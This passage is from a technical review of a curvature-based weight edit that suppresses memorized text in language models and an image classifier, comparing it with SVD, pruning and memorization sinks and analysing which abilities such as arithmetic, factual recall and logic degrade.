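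| Model | Method | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| OLMo-2 7B | Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| OLMo-2 7B | K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| OLMo-2 7B | Truncated SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| OLMo-2 1B | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| OLMo-2 1B | Balanced Subnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
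| OLMo-2 1B | K-FAC edit | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| OLMo-2 1B | Truncated SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

The K-FAC edit stopped nearly all exact recitation of the training passages, and it was far better than Balanced Subnet at suppressing quotations that neither method had used. The comparison is a little unfair to Balanced Subnet, which is meant to remove the passages on its list. Still, the K-FAC edit removed most of the quotations even though it was designed without them, which suggests that memorized texts share something in the weights.

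The results are weaker evidence that curvature is the right way to find the weights that memorized text relies on. In the 7B model, truncated SVD, which doesn't use curvature, did almost as well on the quotations. The difference was about seven quotations out of 512, too few to separate the methods. In the 1B model, the K-FAC edit was clearly better than SVD. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest components of a weight matrix may happen to line up with its high-curvature directions, which would explain why the two edits often have similar effects, but they did not test this directly. They also noticed unusual text in two of the sample outputs after the SVD edit and in none after the K-FAC edit.

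The edit also made the 7B model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity rose from 19.04 to 22.84, which adds about 0.18 to the loss per token and erases more than 90% of its advantage over the unedited 1B model, whose perplexity is 23.19. Merullo and colleagues claim that their edit has a lower perplexity than Balanced Subnet, but this is true only for the 7B model, not the 1B model. Even in the 7B model, Balanced Subnet better preserved the original ranking of likely next tokens, scoring 0.97 on a measure of agreement, compared with 0.91 for the K-FAC edit. On memorized prompts, however, Balanced Subnet often made the model repeat the word "measure" over and over, while the K-FAC edit usually left it writing coherent text.

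Recitation may be the first ability a model loses when it is damaged. If each token has an independent 93% chance of being right, the model reproduces a 48-token passage only 3.4% of the time. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that removing attention heads at random suppressed recitation even more than removing selected ones, although random removal ruined the model's predictions. After the K-FAC edit, on average about 70% of a continuation's length would have to be changed to restore the original, which is far more than an occasional wrong word. But when a model chooses tokens greedily, a single wrong token can make the rest of its output very different from the passage. Comparing the edit with random changes to the same layers that raise perplexity equally would help separate these explanations.

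Some of the text could also still be extracted. When the researchers varied where the prompt began and ended, following Huang and colleagues, the average length of an exact match rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. This increase is smaller in tokens than for the earlier methods that Huang and colleagues tested, but larger in proportion, because the match length doubled.

The method also requires some supervision. K-FAC needs only ordinary text, but the researchers used known memorized passages to choose among the many combinations of layers and thresholds they tried. Goodfire acknowledges this in its account of the work and hopes that statistics of the data alone will eventually be enough. For now, a developer needs some examples of text the model has memorized, though not a list of everything it should forget.

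### Text with many copies

If the averaging argument is right, very frequent text should be harder to remove. If 10 of the 1,000 examples are copies of the memorized passage, and each has a curvature of 100 along its private direction, the average is 1, the same as for the shared skill. An edit based on exact averages could no longer separate the passage from the skill. K-FAC averages each factor separately, so the passage would need 100 copies to reach the same value.

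Real duplicate counts are mostly far too low for this to happen. Counting one token position per copy, a passage with 1,000 copies in a trillion-token corpus would appear an average of 0.02 times in a sample of 20 million tokens. For most memorized passages, then, the K-FAC sample contains no copy, and the estimate reflects only how little ordinary text uses the weight directions the passage relies on. Only text that takes up a sizeable share of the corpus, such as the most common licences and website boilerplate, should look like a shared skill.

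The prediction also assumes that each copy keeps the same curvature. A model becomes more confident about a passage as it sees more copies, and greater confidence lowers the curvature. Garg and colleagues found that duplicate pictures with conflicting labels had some of the highest curvatures in their datasets, while duplicates with the same label did not stand out. A passage with twice as many copies may therefore contribute less than twice as much to the average.

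No study seems to have measured how the average curvature of the weights varies with the number of times a passage is duplicated. The closest work measures how curvature varies with the frequency of classes, which in a language model are individual tokens. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, trained a linear classifier on data where some classes were much more common than others. At the start, the curvature of the weights for a class was unrelated to how common the class was. As the model learned to classify examples correctly, curvature became correlated with frequency, because the weights for each class then mainly affected examples of that class. They saw similar behaviour in the last layer of deep networks. This supports the idea that frequently used weights have high curvature, but the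 result may not extend to duplicated passages, because a passage shares many of the weights it uses with other text.

Eichin and colleagues did separate memorized passages by duplicate count, but measured gradients instead of curvature. The loss on passages with more than five copies was the most sensitive to changes in the weights. The loss on rare memorized passages was less sensitive late in training. Other training seldom disturbs the directions that store these rare passages. If ordinary text also seldom uses those directions, the K-FAC edit should suppress rare memorized passages more than repeated ones.

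Merullo and colleagues removed near-identical passages from their test set and did not break down the results by duplicate count. Their sample outputs give at most a hint of whether duplication matters. After the edit, both the 7B and the 1B model could still continue the preamble to the United States Constitution, which appears on many web pages, but neither could continue the witches' chant from *Macbeth*, which is also widely quoted. The Hubble models have controlled duplicate counts, so they would allow a proper test.

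### Memorized labels in an image classifier

It is hard to tell how much of a passage a language model has stored, so Merullo and colleagues also tested the edit on an image classifier, where they could control what the model had to memorize. They trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet after giving 10% of the pictures random labels, which the model could learn only by memorizing them. They edited the MLP layers in the first and last blocks, keeping 75% of the curvature mass.

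| | Random labels reproduced | True labels given for the same pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| K-FAC edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| Truncated SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

The edited model mostly stopped giving the random labels and gave the true ones instead, even though it had never trained on the true labels of those pictures. Evidently it could already classify them correctly, and the memorized labels had been overriding that ability. Accuracy on new pictures rose by 4.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the model had lost by training on random labels. The advantage over SVD is also clearer than in the 7B language model.

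This is the best evidence that the edit removes memorization in particular, because general damage would not make a classifier more accurate. But the case is favourable, because the stored labels were wrong and the model could produce better answers without them. If an edit removes the wording of a speech from a language model, no general ability can supply it. The separation also depended on how the classifier was trained. Stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, usually increased the difference between high-curvature and low-curvature directions.

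### Exact curvature in small networks

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in networks small enough that they could calculate each layer's Fisher matrix exactly, without K-FAC's assumption of independence. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR10 and 500 randomly labeled images of random noise. They then limited one layer at a time to its highest-curvature directions and measured how accuracy recovered as they restored more of these directions.

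With about 45 directions kept in the first layer, the network had nearly full accuracy on real pictures but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. Guessing would get 10% right, so some memorization remained. In the last layer, accuracy on real pictures and on noise rose together, and no cutoff separated them. An edit guided by curvature can therefore fail completely in the wrong layer, and using the method on larger models requires finding suitable layers.

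In a second experiment, they gave 10% of the real pictures wrong labels. The outcome now depended on which pictures they used to calculate the curvature. In one of the later layers, correctly labelled pictures alone gave a clear separation, while a sample of all the training pictures gave a much weaker one. When they edited all the layers together, the separation broke down unless they used only correctly labelled pictures. But anyone who already knows which labels are wrong has much less need for a method that finds memorized examples. Merullo and colleagues calculated curvature from a general sample and still got a strong effect in their image classifier, although they edited only two chosen layers.

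Bernstein and colleagues also measured how many examples rely on each direction, which average curvature leaves out. If $c_i$ is the contribution of example *i* to the curvature along a direction, the participation ratio over *n* examples is

$$\Psi = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i c_i^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if every example contributes equally and 1/*n* if only one contributes. In the first layer of the network trained on noise images, the ratio fell about tenfold from the highest-curvature directions to the lowest, and the noise images contributed mostly to the lowest, as the averaging argument predicts. In the network trained on wrong labels, however, correctly and wrongly labelled pictures contributed in the same proportion across the range. Limiting the first layer to its high-curvature directions still affected the two groups differently, so the argument can't be the full explanation.

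Bernstein and colleagues also took one memorized noise image at a time and removed the nine directions to which it was most sensitive. On average, accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on new real pictures fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%. The network seems to have stored the noise images in partly shared directions that mattered little for real pictures. This would help explain how an edit can remove memorized items other than those used to design it.

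Their mathematical model shows when such an edit should help. Each example has *r* informative features and *d* "barcode" features, which are random numbers that identify the example but are unrelated to the right answer. Some training labels are wrong, and a linear model uses the barcodes to fit them. With *n* training examples and a total label-noise variance of *σ*², deleting the barcode weights after training lowers the squared error on new examples by

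$$\Delta R = \sigma^2\, \frac{d}{n - r - d - 1}$$

If *n* − *r* is 400 and *d* is 100, the error falls by about a third of *σ*². In practice, an edit has to identify the barcodes by their low variance, so it can mistake weak informative features for barcodes. In this example, the barcodes have a variance of 1, and any informative feature with a variance below 1.5 gets mixed up with them, so removing low-variance directions also removes useful information. The model predicts that the edit does more harm than good when few labels are wrong, and that removing only some directions works best when many are wrong. This may be why editing improved an image classifier trained on many wrong labels but made language models worse at predicting text, since most of what they memorize is accurate.

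Bernstein and colleagues trained small three-block transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt and apply it to a new number. When trained on a limited set of rules, the transformers first learned to handle new rules, then lost some of that ability as they memorized the training set. Limiting the second MLP layer to high-curvature directions made them worse on the memorized rules but better on new ones, recovering about half of the lost ability. The same edit to any attention layer or either of the other MLP layers only made performance worse.

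This fits Merullo and colleagues' decision to edit MLP layers, but recitation of text may depend more on attention. Eichin and colleagues identified the weights that contributed most to memorizing their test passages, excluding the table that converts tokens into numbers. Setting a very small share of these weights to zero stopped the recitation and had little effect on the control passages. Most of the weights they removed were in attention layers, so an edit confined to MLP layers could leave them untouched.

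## Which abilities fail first when weights are removed

The K-FAC edit that stops a language model from reciting text also damages some of its other abilities. To find out which, Merullo and colleagues ran the edited OLMo-2 7B model on several benchmarks and divided each score by the model's score before the edit. The table gives the range of these ratios for each kind of task, with one example.

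| Kind of task | Share of baseline kept | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% | TriviaQA without a source | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Memorized text | 3–16% | Historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |

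TriviaQA gives the most direct comparison because the researchers tested the model on it both with and without a source. After the edit, the model's score fell by 13.2 percentage points when it had to answer from its weights, but by only 4 points when the prompt included the relevant page.

Damage in general doesn't seem to produce this order. Balanced Subnet, the supervised method that Merullo and colleagues used for comparison, raised the 7B model's perplexity slightly more than the K-FAC edit did. Yet after Balanced Subnet, the model kept 98% of its closed-book TriviaQA score, 93% of its open-book score and 90% of its GSM8K score. Balanced Subnet's training protects performance on ordinary text, though, so the comparison isn't neutral.

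### What the activation ratios measure

Merullo and colleagues also compared the damage to each task with the activity the task produces in the edited layers. Let *x* be the list of numbers that enters a weight matrix, and let $C_B$ be a component of the matrix from a band *B* of the curvature ranking, such as the top 10% or the bottom 50%. The activation ratio compares memorized text with a task:

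$$R_B = \frac{\lVert C_B\, x_{\text{memorized}} \rVert}{\lVert C_B\, x_{\text{task}} \rVert}$$

A high ratio in the bottom band means the task uses the low-curvature directions much less than memorized text does, so removing them should do the task little harm. For OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions with the relevant fact in the prompt, the ratio in the bottom half was about 1.6. Boolean expressions showed a similar pattern. The researchers also calculated the ratios with ordinary text in place of memorized text. Closed-book TriviaQA and SimpleMath, a set of two-digit addition and subtraction problems, used the bottom half more, relative to the top 10%, than ordinary text did.

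These patterns match the damage, but four tasks, two where performance held up after the edit and two where it fell, are too few to show that the ratios predict the whole order. The ratios also leave out half of what determines curvature, which is how much the answer depends on a component's output. Each component has the form *uv*ᵀ, where *u* and *v* have length 1, so its output has size |*v*ᵀ*x*| whatever *u* is. The ratio therefore measures only how strongly the input excites a direction.

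Prompt format can distort such measurements. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, tested 16 models on 24 benchmarks, which they place on a continuum from knowledge to reasoning. In Qwen2.5-7B, they measured how many entries of the internal state were close to zero at the end of each question. In the lower layers, this ordered the benchmarks smoothly. But when they added "Answer:" to the end of every prompt, the differences between benchmarks shrank, and the new order correlated with the old one at only 0.37. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks did not differ significantly on this measure with or without the added word.

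Merullo and colleagues' ratios may have a similar weakness. A SimpleMath prompt consists of five solved sums followed by an unsolved one. This format is unlike ordinary text, which could by itself make the low-curvature directions more active, regardless of how the model solves the sum.

### Wrong sums and missing facts

In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The model has to find the total. It wrote the same correct steps before and after the edit, and both times calculated 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse. The original model then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 260, but the edited model got the tens digit wrong and answered 220.

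Goodfire attributes most of the decline in mathematics to arithmetic errors of this kind. Other scores support this. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on multistep arithmetic and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects, while scores on most of the logic tasks changed little. But neither account of the work breaks down the errors by type. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that final-answer accuracy can't distinguish arithmetic errors from logical ones. A direct test would give the edited model the correct result of every calculation and check whether its GSM8K score returned to 67.5%.

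Merullo and colleagues also give an example in which the edit seems to improve reasoning. The model had to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is false. The original model answered "True" and the edited model answered "False". But both wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as true. The edited model also applied "or" before "and", although "and" takes priority. It reached the right answer only because "and False" makes any expression false. Faulty reasoning will often produce the right answer when a task has only two possible answers.

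Merullo and colleagues compared recall of 26 types of fact. Accuracy on the names of company CEOs fell by 78% relative to baseline, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, changed by only a few points. They conclude that rarer relations are more fragile. However, they took their ranking of relations from earlier work rather than counting how often each occurs in OLMo-2's training data. That ranking reflects how readily an older OLMo model, trained on different data, had learned a simple linear representation of each relation, which only roughly follows frequency.

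The relations also differ in how easy they are to guess. A model that has lost a country's largest city can often still get it right by naming the most famous one, but it has no comparable way to guess a company's CEO. A fairer comparison would use common and rare facts of the same type, such as the CEOs of well-known and obscure companies.

### Correcting for guessing

Guessing also affects the multiple-choice benchmarks. If guessing alone scores *c*, the share of real skill that survives the edit is

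$$\text{skill kept} = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - c}{s_{\text{before}} - c}$$

The mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro have ten options, so guessing scores about 10%. The edit lowered the model's accuracy from 23.39% to 15.84%, which is 68% of the baseline. But the model kept only 5.84 of its original 13.39 points above chance, or about 44%. Its score on the computer science questions stayed at 26%, so it kept all of its baseline accuracy there with or without the correction for chance.

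The same correction applies to the BigBench-Hard logic tasks with a known number of options. In "Web of lies", the model must decide whether a person is telling the truth, given what others say. In "Navigate", it must decide whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point. In logical deduction, it must put objects in order from clues, and in tracking, it must follow objects as people swap them.

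| Task | Chance | Before | After | Share of baseline | Skill kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 50% | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% | 118% |
| Web of lies | 50% | 82.4% | 82.8% | 100% | 101% |
| Formal fallacies | 50% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 96% | 50% |
| Navigate | 50% | 70.8% | 62.4% | 88% | 60% |
| Logical deduction, 3 objects | 33.3% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 108% | 119% |
| Logical deduction, 5 objects | 20% | 40.4% | 40.4% | 100% | 100% |
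| Logical deduction, 7 objects | 14.3% | 32.8% | 30.4% | 93% | 87% |
| Tracking, 3 objects | 33.3% | 34.8% | 37.2% | 107% | n/a |
| Tracking, 5 objects | 20% | 20.4% | 19.2% | 94% | n/a |
| Tracking, 7 objects | 14.3% | 15.2% | 16.8% | 111% | n/a |

The tracking tasks provide no evidence that reasoning survives, because the model already scored at chance before the edit. The formal fallacies task is almost as uninformative, since the model started only 4 points above chance. Scores move in steps of 0.4 points, which implies 250 questions per task. The 4.8-point gain on Boolean expressions is therefore a net gain of 12 questions.

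The other results still support the contrast between logic and mathematics. Across the first seven tasks, the model scored a total of 145.6 points above chance before the edit and 142.4 after it, so it kept 98%. The largest loss was on Navigate, which usually involves adding up steps in different directions and so may depend on arithmetic. For this model, correcting for guessing widens the gap between logic and multiple-choice mathematics. It also reveals large differences between tasks that the narrow range of 95% to 106% hides.

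Guessing may also affect one of the closed-book results. OLMo-2 7B scored 80.7% on PopQA before the edit and 59.8% after it. Hong and colleagues recorded only 19.2% for an OLMo 2 7B model on a test of the same name, so Merullo and colleagues probably used an easier version. If that version offered four options, correcting for guessing would lower the share of skill the model kept from 74% to 62%.

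Tasks also differ in how many steps the model must get right in a row. Suppose a GSM8K solution contains four calculations, each with the same independent chance of success. The original model's score of 67.5% then implies that it gets about 91% of calculations right, and the edited model's 44.7% implies about 82%. The edited model would keep 90% of the original's accuracy on single calculations but only 66% of its score on whole problems. Exact recitation requires even more correct steps in a row, which partly explains the wide gap between memorized text and everything else. The number of steps can't explain all of the damage to mathematics, because the edited model also did much worse on SimpleMath, where each question is a single calculation.

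### Memorization, rarity or precision

Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about why some tasks are more fragile than others. One possibility is that the model has memorized answers to sums and questions, and the edit deletes them. Another is that arithmetic and factual recall use general mechanisms that ordinary text seldom requires. K-FAC would give those mechanisms low curvature even if they had nothing to do with memorization. Finally, arithmetic may need more precision than logic. A small error in an internal number can turn 260 into 220, but the same error may not change the answer to a logic puzzle, because the right option still scores highest.

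Two experiments could help separate these explanations for the drop in arithmetic. In one, researchers would take sums that cover only half of the possible pairs of numbers and add them to the text from which K-FAC estimates curvature. In the other, they would change the same layers at random, by enough to raise perplexity as much as the K-FAC edit does. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

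| Explanation | K-FAC edit after adding half of the sums | Random changes to the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized answers | Spares the added sums but not the others | Harm arithmetic less than the K-FAC edit does |
| Rarely used mechanism | Spares both halves | Harm arithmetic less than the K-FAC edit does |
| Need for precision | Spares both halves | Harm arithmetic about as much as the K-FAC edit does |

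The first experiment is practical because it requires no retraining. Bernstein and colleagues have shown in small image classifiers that the choice of examples used to estimate curvature can decide whether an edit works. Balanced Subnet has only a mild effect on GSM8K, which is some evidence that precision isn't the whole explanation, though the method's training may have protected arithmetic. The explanations could also be true together, since tracing studies have found that a model doing a single addition uses both a memorized table of one-digit sums and an imprecise estimate of the total.

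For facts, it is harder to tell whether the edit removes them because they are memorized or because they are rarely needed. The model had to store the name of a company's CEO separately, and few texts use it. Adding half of the CEOs to the K-FAC sample would show whether the edit can spare particular facts. If the names of the other CEOs also survived, that would suggest the original edit had damaged a shared step of retrieval.

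### Pruning

Developers often prune models, removing weights to make them cheaper to run. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) used pruning to compare factual recall with the use of information in the prompt. Their main method, SparseGPT, sets weights to zero one layer at a time and adjusts the remaining weights to change the layer's outputs as little as possible. They applied it to OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights and recorded how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by 5% relative to the original model.

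| Task | Weights removed within a 5% relative loss |
|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | 30–40% |
| Open-book questions | 50–60% |
| Questions where the prompt contradicts a known fact | 70% |
| Learning a rule from examples in the prompt | 60–70% |

The order agrees with Merullo and colleagues' results, although SparseGPT doesn't use loss curvature in the same way and prunes attention layers as well as MLP layers. Some of the rule-learning tasks have only two possible answers, so the 5% limit understates the damage. A model that fell from 80% to 76% would stay within the limit but lose 13% of its accuracy above chance. This problem affects the open-book results less because the model has to write out the answer. When the prompt contradicts a known fact, pruning may help by weakening the memory that conflicts with the prompt. OPT-30B's accuracy on that task improved by 9.7% at one level of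 pruning.

Jin and colleagues also pruned the MLP and attention layers of LLaMA-13B separately. Removing 60% of the MLP weights reduced factual recall by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights, while the two kinds of layer seemed equally important for learning from examples. Part of the difference between closed-book and open-book results after the K-FAC edit may therefore come from editing MLP layers rather than from choosing low-curvature directions.

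A pruned model can still retain a fact when it answers a question about it wrongly. In an example from *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a model correctly dated the discovery of the Azores to around 1427 before pruning but answered "the 15th century" afterwards. The first token of the original answer was still the pruned model's third choice, and the model picked the correct date from a list of options. Tests that require a written answer can therefore make knowledge look more damaged than multiple-choice tests do. This effect may exaggerate the difference between closed-book questions and logic after the K-FAC edit, but it can't explain the damage to MMLU-Pro mathematics, which is multiple-choice.

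Pruning can also damage reasoning when a problem requires a long chain of thought. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports that a pruned reasoning model lost 1.9 percentage points on GSM8K and 3.1 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but 14 on the harder AIME. Its chains of thought on GSM8K grew from 386 to 799 tokens. On AIME, the share of answers that reached the length limit rose by 13.1 points, which could explain much of the loss.

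*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) examines pruned models that can still reason their way to the correct answer but then repeat themselves without committing to it. Many of the tasks in Merullo and colleagues' study need only a short answer or a few steps, so their results are weak evidence about whether long reasoning would survive a K-FAC edit. Goodfire lists advanced mathematics in more capable models as an open question.

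### When removing weights improves recall

Removing part of a weight matrix sometimes makes a model better at answering factual questions. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, applied truncated SVD to one weight matrix at a time and searched for the layer and amount of deletion that improved accuracy most. In GPT-J, deleting components from a single late MLP layer raised accuracy on a set of Wikipedia facts from 13.3% to 24.1%. The model's perplexity on its training data rose only slightly, from 4.8 to at most 5.0.

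The improvement came mainly on facts that were rare in the training data. Merullo and colleagues found the opposite pattern for relations. Before the deletion, GPT-J had usually answered questions about the rare facts with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small components, the model produced either common words or a wrong answer of the right type. The small components had evidently been interfering with facts stored elsewhere in the model.

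The results don't necessarily conflict, because Sharma and colleagues chose deletions that improved factual recall, while Merullo and colleagues chose theirs to suppress recitation. GPT-J also started with a very low score, so it had more room to improve than OLMo-2, which got 74.9% of the relations right before the edit. Together, the results show that rare facts are not always the first to fail. The outcome depends on whether the deleted components help the model produce the fact or lead it to another answer.

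### Storage and computation during training

Researchers can also vary a model's capacity before training, which avoids damaging a finished model. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. With 64 experts and two active per token, an MLP layer can store information in all 64 but uses only 1/32 of those weights to process a token. Researchers can therefore vary how much the model can store separately from how much computation it uses per token.

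In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained small models to memorize an invented phone book. Mixture-of-experts models memorized as many numbers as ordinary models with the same total number of weights, even though they used far fewer weights per token. They then trained models to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50 points. Adding experts helped little with new networks, where accuracy depended mainly on the number of weights used per token.

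They found a similar difference in models trained on about 65 billion tokens of text. Scores on factual questions followed the total number of weights, while scores on mathematics and common sense depended more on the number of active weights. On mathematics problems, the larger mixture-of-experts models had a bigger gap between their scores on training examples and on new ones, which suggests that they relied more on memorization. These results are evidence that facts mostly need storage and reasoning needs more computation per token. They don't show that a trained model keeps facts and reasoning in different weight directions, because the same experts could contribute to both.

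Facts and computer code also benefit from different model sizes. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models with 40 million to 8 billion weights at nine levels of computing power. The computation needed for training is roughly

$$B \approx 6pt$$

where *p* is the number of weights and *t* is the number of training tokens. At a fixed budget *B*, doubling the size of the model halves the amount of text it can train on. Factual questions did best with larger models and less text, while code did best with smaller models and more text.

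Roberts and colleagues then checked whether this difference came from the mix of training data. At the smallest budget, they varied the share of factual text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to 84%. Increasing either share favoured larger models for that skill, but factual questions still called for more weights than code at the same share. They measured the loss on the correct answer, so guessing is not a problem. They used code to represent reasoning because reasoning is hard to define, but writing code also requires remembering commands and libraries.

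Jin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in OPT models trained on the same amount of text. Going from 30 billion weights to 13 billion reduced closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, while open-book accuracy stayed within 5% even at 6.7 billion weights. Wang and colleagues also found that knowledge scores rose more steadily than reasoning scores as models grew. They caution that larger models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of size alone.

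The size of the contrast in Wang and colleagues' study also depends on how one measures improvement. Between the Gemma 3 models with 4 billion and 27 billion weights, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 61.2% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and from 81.4% to 92.7% on GSM8K, a set of math problems. The gain in percentage points was larger for medical knowledge. But the larger model made 61% fewer errors than the smaller one on GSM8K and only 31% fewer on MedMCQA, so by that measure mathematics improved more.

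## Whether knowledge and reasoning can be kept apart

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy said that training on web text does two unrelated things: it gives a model knowledge, and it develops general algorithms for solving problems. He wants researchers to remove much of the knowledge and keep the algorithms, which he calls the cognitive core. He suspects that memory makes models worse at generalizing, because they rely on what they have stored and do poorly on tasks unlike anything on the web, whereas people are bad at memorizing and so have to look for general patterns. He thinks a core with about a billion weights could be very good, as long as it recognized when it needed to look something up.

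The proposal depends on four premises, and there is a serious objection to each.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| Reasoning uses mechanisms that many inputs share | Some methods of reasoning are specialized and seldom needed |
| Facts use narrow mechanisms | Recalling a fact also takes steps that many other facts share |
| Developers can remove the narrow mechanisms or move their contents outside the model | The rest of the model may have come to depend on them |
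| What remains can still reason | Reasoning about a subject takes knowledge of that subject |

The K-FAC edit gives the premise about reasoning some support, since it left performance on logic puzzles mostly intact. But it damaged arithmetic, perhaps because ordinary text seldom requires it, and it could also damage other general methods, such as balancing chemical equations. Goodfire raises the possibility of retraining a few of the lost abilities after the edit. That might restore arithmetic, but developers would have to know which abilities were missing.

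Facts seem narrower than reasoning, because few inputs depend on any particular fact. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing one neuron could disrupt recall of facts about a single person. But recalling facts about different people probably involves some of the same later steps, so an edit to one fact could damage recall in general. The edit could also miss part of the fact if the model encodes it separately for different kinds of question.

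### Separating memorized text during training

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested whether developers can remove memorized text without damaging the rest of a model. They trained small models on children's stories, 100 of which appeared 128 times each. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the memorized text and switched those neurons off. Removing the ordinary stories harmed the models' predictions on new stories more than removing the random strings did. One method also removed the strings easily but struggled with the stories.

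This is probably because a model can store an ordinary story by slightly adjusting the mechanisms it already uses to predict stories, but those mechanisms don't help with random tokens. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, standard training of a simplified network is biased toward this shared solution over a separate one.

They next tried to keep the two apart from the start, by letting the repeated stories change only one group of neurons in each MLP layer (the memorization neurons) and all other text change only the rest (the general neurons). These models predicted new stories worse than normally trained models did, partly because the general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Switching off the memorization neurons did further damage, which grew as training went on, because the general neurons had adapted to having them active. This co-adaptation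 is a problem for any plan to remove stored content, because a model can keep all of that content in known neurons and still not work properly without them.

A proposed method, memorization sinks, avoids both problems. In each MLP layer, 70% of the neurons are shared and train on all text. The other 30% form a pool, and each passage activates about a third of it. An ID number determines which pool neurons a passage activates, so every copy activates the same ones. Training on other text keeps overwriting the passage's exact wording in the shared neurons, but it changes the passage's pool neurons less often, so the wording builds up there. Since each pool neuron is off most of the time, the shared neurons don't come to depend on it. After training, the developer switches off the whole pool.

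In the small models, this raised the loss on the repeated stories from nearly zero to about two-thirds of its level in a model that had not memorized them. The small models still predicted new stories about as well as normally trained models did. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained mostly on web text, the method closed at least half the gap in loss between repeated and new stories, so the shared neurons still held some memorized text.

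Memorization sinks separate recitation from everything else, not facts from reasoning. The capital of France appears in thousands of passages with different ID numbers, so a model would probably learn it in the shared neurons, along with grammar. Ghosal and colleagues suggest labelling text by topic instead, which might isolate whole subjects. They measured loss but did not test reasoning or deliberate attempts to extract the text. The method also has to recognize copies of a passage to give them the same ID. It still worked when 10% of repetitions had the wrong ID but not when 50% did, and near-duplicates in web text would cause many such errors.

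### The value of memorizing rare cases

Removing memorized examples could make a model less accurate even if the removal left everything else intact. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when data have a long tail of rare cases, a learner must memorize single examples to approach the best possible accuracy, and that some of the examples it memorizes will be useless.

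He treats each class of data as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species photographed from many angles. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, and a learner often can't label a subpopulation correctly until it has seen an example. In a training set of *n* examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Storing that one example is worthwhile if the subpopulation makes up around 1/*n* of all cases, because similar cases will probably come up again, but it gains almost nothing if the subpopulation is far rarer. The learner can't tell from a single example which is true.

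Suppose a program learns to diagnose patients from 1,000 records. Besides the common illnesses, there are 200 rare diseases that each account for one patient in 1,000, and 100,000 extremely rare conditions that each account for one in a million. The program can diagnose any of these diseases or conditions only if its records include a case of it. A condition with frequency *α* appears exactly once in *n* records with probability *nα*(1 − *α*)^(*n*−1). With 1,000 records, this is about 37% for each rare disease and 0.1% for each extremely rare condition.

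| | Rare diseases | Freak conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conditions | 200 | 100,000 |
| Share of all patients | 20% | 10% |
| Conditions expected to appear exactly once | 74 | 100 |
| Accuracy gained by storing those records, in percentage points | 7.4 | 0.01 |

More than half of the 174 single records are nearly useless. But a program that ignores them all gives up 7.4 percentage points of accuracy, and it can't pick out the useful ones. In general, if a learner fails to fit *m* of the examples that appear once, its expected error exceeds the best achievable by at least

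$$\tau_1 m, \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

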